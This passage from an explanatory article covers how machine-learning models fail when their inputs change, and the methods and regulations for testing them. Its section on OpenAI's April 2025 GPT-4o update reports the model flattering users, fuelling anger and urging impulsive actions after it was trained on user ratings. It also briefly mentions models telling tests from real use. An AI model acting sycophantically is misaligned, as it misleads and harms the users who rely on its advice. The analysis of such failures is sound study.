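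Their study did not test whether the networks recognised the hospital. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) came closer to testing this, using models that link X-rays to written reports. A simple classifier could recover information about an image's source from the models' internal representations, and methods that removed more of this information also reduced accuracy more. However, the source labels came from how the data set was organised, not from verified hospital names, and a model may contain information that does not affect its answers.

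*RoentMod* gives more direct evidence of a different shortcut, in which current general-purpose X-ray models use signs of one disease as evidence for another. Researchers showed this with a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray while preserving the rest of the image. Adding the edited images to the training data removed the shortcut. So current medical models can still rely on the wrong features, but the evidence that they rely on the hospital itself is weaker than it was for the 2018 models.

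### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well on offline evaluations (fixed sets of questions), including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy.

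Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They were concerned about its tone and style but did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive metrics than to these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It presented this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the cause.

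A made-up example shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.9 on user ratings.

| Weight on main reward | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither reward has changed, but training with the second set of weights favours flattery. Training for longer on that combined reward would make flattering answers more common, as in the experiments where language models over-optimised a flawed reward. The A/B tests could not correct the error because they also relied on users' immediate reactions, such as ratings and preferences between two answers, and a user may like an answer that encourages a bad decision.

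The response was quick because OpenAI still had the earlier model. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to several changes in how it approves models:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
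- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing by experts carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who agree to give direct feedback.

### When the world changes after deployment

The sepsis model, the X-ray classifiers and the GPT-4o update had their faults from the beginning. A model that starts out accurate can also become less accurate through drift, because the world changes while the model's parameters stay the same.

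One cause is a change in how people record information. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) tested sepsis models built from the published input lists of Epic's model and a competitor, Dascena's, and trained on a research database of hospital records. These were replicas, so the results do not measure either commercial product. Over the years, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.20 for the models with Epic's inputs, but by only 0.02 to 0.05 for those with Dascena's. A major cause was the 2015 switch to a newer version of the international diagnosis codes. The weight a model has learned to give an old code has no effect once hospitals stop entering that code. Retraining the models without diagnosis codes reduced the drop by 0.15.

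The mix of patients can change too, and this alone can make a model's alerts less reliable. In the Michigan data, Epic's first model raised an alert for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of the others. If sepsis became half as common and those rates stayed the same, the share of correct alerts would fall from 12% to about 6%.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the patient mix within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan turned the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there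 were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the increase was to be expected because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

Slower drift is harder to notice. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 1.83 million patient records from Maryland, in which models that predict deaths in hospital remained effective for more than a year after training but gradually got worse. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in Epic's new model, but they followed it for less than six months.

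A model can also change the data that people use to judge it. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders count as signs of suspected infection under Sepsis-3, so the alert can look correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Wong, Currey and colleagues considered this risk in their study and found no significant change in sepsis rates after hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests that the effect was small there.

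Drift affects chatbots as well, because people find new uses for them. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A flattering answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

More training on the original data cannot prevent drift, because those data describe the world before the change. Retraining on recent data can help, but only after someone notices the problem and collects new, reliably labelled examples. Removing an unstable input also helped in the replica experiment, and engineers could have done that before the codes changed if they had known the change was coming.

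## What evidence would justify relying on a model on new inputs?

The best evidence is a test on labelled inputs from the setting where people will use the model, with enough examples to measure the failure rate that matters. A held-out score provides this evidence only if the held-out data come from that setting. When they don't, developers can look for weaknesses with stress tests, attach guarantees to predictions, or have the model pass difficult inputs to a person. Each method rests on assumptions, many of which can fail when the setting changes.

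### Stress tests

A stress test measures a model on inputs likely to expose a particular weakness. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes three kinds. Subgroup tests score parts of the data separately, shift tests use data from a different source, and contrastive tests change one feature of an input and check how this affects the output. Testing on the X-rays from Indiana was a shift test, and swapping the doctor and the lawyer in a sentence is a contrastive test.

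A model can score much lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. On *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, GPT-4o (by then an old model) scored 86.7 on familiar images and 58.9 on the harder of two unfamiliar sets. A low score proves that the model has the weakness being tested, but doing well is evidence only about the kind of change in the test.

The main burden is labelling. By the formula for held-out data, measuring one group's accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 740 labelled examples. A developer who wants to find which of 20 groups has the lowest accuracy needs all 20 estimates to be that precise at once, which takes about 1,340 examples per group, or nearly 27,000 in total.

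Repeating the stress test on copies of the model trained with different seeds shows how much a good result depended on luck. If one in five runs produces a model with a serious weakness, the chance of getting at least one such model is 67% with five runs and 96% with 14. Each seed requires another training run, which is practical for a small classifier but rarely for pretraining a large language model.

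Comparing separately trained copies of a model doesn't require labels. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a finding that the rate at which such copies disagree predicts their test error. It also proposes deciding between two equally good causal models by searching for the smallest intervention on which they disagree. Disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because every copy may have learned the same shortcut.

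### Training models to disagree

Changing the seed leaves it to chance whether two copies use different features. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained sets of models to fit the same data in different ways. Their method compares the models' input gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each part of the input changes. For two models with input gradients g₁ and g₂, training adds the penalty

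cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / (|g₁|² |g₂|²)

which is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, both equal the label in every training example, where the label is +1 or −1. One model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. Both fit the data perfectly, and their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give a penalty of zero. But they give opposite answers whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, so a developer who compares them on such inputs can see that the training data do not determine which feature to use.

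With images, this penalty alone mostly produced models that depended on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. They learn those directions from unlabelled images, which ideally include the unfamiliar kinds the model is expected to handle in use.

One experiment tested a method for training diverse models on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training data, any one of the four pictures was enough to predict the label. In each of the four test sets, only one picture predicted it, and that picture was different in each set. An ordinary model scored 99.8% on the test set where the handwritten digit predicted the label and about 50%, which is chance, on the other three. After eight diverse models were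 trained, fine-tuned and combined, the best model for each test set scored 85.4% on average. Training directly on data like each test set gave 85.5%.

On tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data, an ordinary classifier scored 68.4%, while the best result from a set of 12 diverse models was 82.5%. NoisyStudent, another method in the same comparison, was more accurate than either, at 86.7%.

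The results for diverse models also assume perfect selection, because the researchers used the test answers to pick the best model. The training data can't identify the best model, and the best one for one group of new hospitals was typically not the best for another. However, accuracy on fewer than 1,000 labelled images from the test hospitals was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on the full set of images from those hospitals. A small labelled sample from the new setting may therefore be enough to choose a model, even if it is too small to train one.

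Later methods require fewer resources. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need, present in some earlier methods, for a separate set of unfamiliar images on which to make the models disagree. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) starts from one trained model. It randomly changes the parameters of one layer, then adjusts the next layer to restore the original signals on familiar data. Repeating this produces a family of models that agree on familiar inputs but can disagree on others.

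### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model and needs only labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the following procedure for a classifier, where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the accepted chance of missing the right answer:

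1. Give each calibration example a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, return every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are nine calibration examples and the target is 80%, so α is 0.2. The sorted scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.70, and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.55 for squirrel, 0.33 for marmot and 0.12 for fox, the set is {squirrel, marmot}. If it gives squirrel 0.95, the set contains only squirrel.

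The guarantee comes from counting. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine others, its own score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks among the ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of ranking among the lowest eight, in which case the set contains the right label. In general,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit assumes a rule for breaking ties.

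This holds even for a bad model, but the prediction sets may then be too large to be useful. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that they can be infinite. The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) is typically between 88% and 92% for a particular calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates consider a calibration set of this size enough for most purposes.

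Coverage is also an average over inputs, so all the misses could fall on one group. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this, provided each new input's group is known and each group has enough calibration examples.

### When calibration data and real inputs differ

The counting argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally likely. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that a change in the mix of inputs is enough to break exchangeability. Suppose coverage is 95% on easy inputs and 45% on hard ones. Overall coverage is 90% if 10% of inputs are hard, but falls to 70% if half are.

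Weighting the calibration examples can correct for such a change when the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model for medical scans whose calibration set is half infants and half adults, while 95% of the patients in use are adults. Each adult example gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each infant example a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The weights restore the guarantee only if the developer knows these ratios, which are hard to estimate for whole images, as opposed to age groups.

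Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, dealt with drift whose form is unknown. They give calibration example i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, usually higher for recent examples, and prove that

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ measures how much the probability distribution of the whole dataset would change if example i and the new example were swapped. For example, if 500 recent examples have a dᵢ of 0.02 and 500 old ones have a dᵢ of 0.4, equal weights could lose up to 21 percentage points of coverage. Giving the old examples zero weight reduces the maximum loss to 2 points. On Australian electricity data, the standard method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long period, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to it. The bound rarely gives a usable number because nobody knows the dᵢ.

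Other methods use unlabelled inputs from the new setting. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses them to estimate and reduce the loss of coverage. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own predictions as stand-in labels. In image experiments, this recovered some of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger.

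Coverage can fail even when the inputs don't change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines two settings that operators often change after training: the numerical precision of the weights, and the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. In one example, eight small language models answered multiple-choice questions with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90% coverage. Calibrating under the same settings gave 90.2%, while calibrating under other settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% at worst.

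The effect varied widely between models and data sets, and some mismatches raised coverage. A developer who knows the possible settings can calibrate under each one and use the highest q. This restores the guarantee for every one of those settings but produces larger sets.

### Certified robustness

Image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size will alter the model's answer on a particular input.

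The main method for large networks is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to the image many times, classify every noisy copy and return the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in the accuracy-on-the-line formula. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

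These regions are small. A radius of 1.0 allows a change to one pixel value across its full range, or to 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. If all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input change equally, each can change by about two thirds of a step. Moving the camera or switching to another hospital's scanner would usually change an image by much more.

The table shows the share of ImageNet images that a smoothed classifier got right with a certificate of at least the given radius.

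| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Improved method, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The later figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), whose method uses an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The figures are based on only 100 images, so each could be off by several percentage points.

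The certificates also take a lot of computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, report that certification usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each input, and propose an approximation that reduces the computation nearly tenfold. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by the original method takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image on one GPU. Methods that trace the exact effect of every possible change through the network avoid random sampling but take too much time and memory for large models.

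A certificate guarantees that a model's answer will stay the same under small changes to the input, but that answer may be wrong. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. All its answers can be certified, although the classifier is useless. A model's answer can also be certified for an image that an attacker has already altered.

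### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model can be safer if it abstains on inputs unlike its training data and passes them to a person. This requires a detector that scores how unfamiliar each input looks. The usual measure of such a detector, which *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) defines, is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A perfect detector would accept none, and random scores would accept 95%.

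Current detectors miss many unfamiliar images. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a simple detector based on the classifier's confidence accepted 57% of unfamiliar images on average across five test sets, while the best version of the paper's new detector accepted 40%. On SSB-hard, a set of images that closely resemble the familiar classes, the new detector accepted 77%, slightly more than the simple one.

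A stronger classifier helps, but not on every test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tried 21 detectors on one such classifier. The best accepted 33% of SSB-hard images as familiar, but 65% of the paper's own 655 test images, which come from ImageNet's validation set. Some of SSB-hard's supposedly unfamiliar images contain familiar objects, which explains part of the 33%. In a small sample without such images, the best detector accepted 24%.

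Good results can also mislead. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes one inflated gain to the model recognising which data set an image came from, much as the X-ray classifiers recognised the hospital.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the inputs a detector rejects are familiar. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector accepts 65% of those but also rejects 5% of the familiar inputs. It rejects 35 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so a person has to handle 530 cases, of which only 7% are unfamiliar. Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on the share of familiar inputs that a detector rejects, but not on the share of unfamiliar inputs that it misses.

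Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure the classifier's uncertainty, but a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a cat and confidently call a fox a dog. Other detectors measure an input's distance from the training data in the network's internal representation, but an input can be far away without being of a new kind. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that larger models and more data won't remove these errors. Letting a model abstain still helps when its uncertainty is a good guide to error, but developers have to measure how many errors this catches in the setting where they will use the model.

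### How many trials rule out a rare failure?

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A limit of one in a million takes about three million trials. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.8 trillion trials for a margin of one in a million, because it does not take advantage of the fact that the measured rate is zero.

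Any failure raises the number of trials required:

| Failures in n trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Trials for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

To have a 90% chance of passing with no failures in three million trials, a model also needs a true failure rate of about one in 28 million, which is far below the limit. If a person needs ten seconds to check each answer, checking all three million takes about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work.

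The trials must also be independent. Three million video frames from 1,000 car journeys may amount to little more than 1,000 trials, since the frames from one journey share the same road, weather and camera. In the extreme case where all the frames from a journey succeed or fail together, the limit is 0.3% of journeys.

Even a valid limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs from the same source as the trials. Suppose a model fails on every input of a certain kind, and that kind makes up one in ten million of the test inputs. The model has a 74% chance of passing three million trials without a failure. If the same kind makes up 1% of inputs in another country, the model will fail there about once in every 100 uses. Stress tests can find such a weakness with far fewer examples, but they don't measure how often it will cause failures in use.

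### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release tests a model on a small scale in the setting where it will be used, so the trials use the kind of inputs it will have to handle. A hospital can first record a model's predictions without showing them to doctors. A software company can start with volunteers or a small share of users and expand if the results are good. Real inputs also make it harder for a language model to distinguish a test from ordinary use.

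A staged release can reveal failures too rare to appear in a smaller test. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 3,000 conversations has a 3% chance of including at least one, while a first stage of 300,000 has a 95% chance. But about three users in that stage will receive a dangerous answer, and the developer will learn of it only if someone recognises and reports it. A staged release therefore needs an earlier version that the developer can quickly restore. It also needs a measure of harm that is independent of the training reward, which OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update lacked.

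Monitoring continues these checks after full release. Some signals, such as the jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, don't require labels. They can show that something has changed, but fresh labels are needed to measure whether the model has become less accurate. With 400 labelled cases a month, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 1.5 percentage points, so a fall to 85% would probably be detectable within a month, but a fall to 89% would not.

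### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but sets no numerical minimum. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they have defined in advance, and Article 10 requires them to use data that take account of the place and circumstances of use.

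Under Article 72, providers must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after it goes on the market. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

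In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model can be such a change. Since a 2022 change in the law, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA says the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

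The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a plan might allow retraining on records from new hospitals if the updated model meets fixed accuracy targets for every patient group. The plan's tests matter because retraining produces a new model, and trials of the old version don't establish an upper bound on the new model's failure rate.
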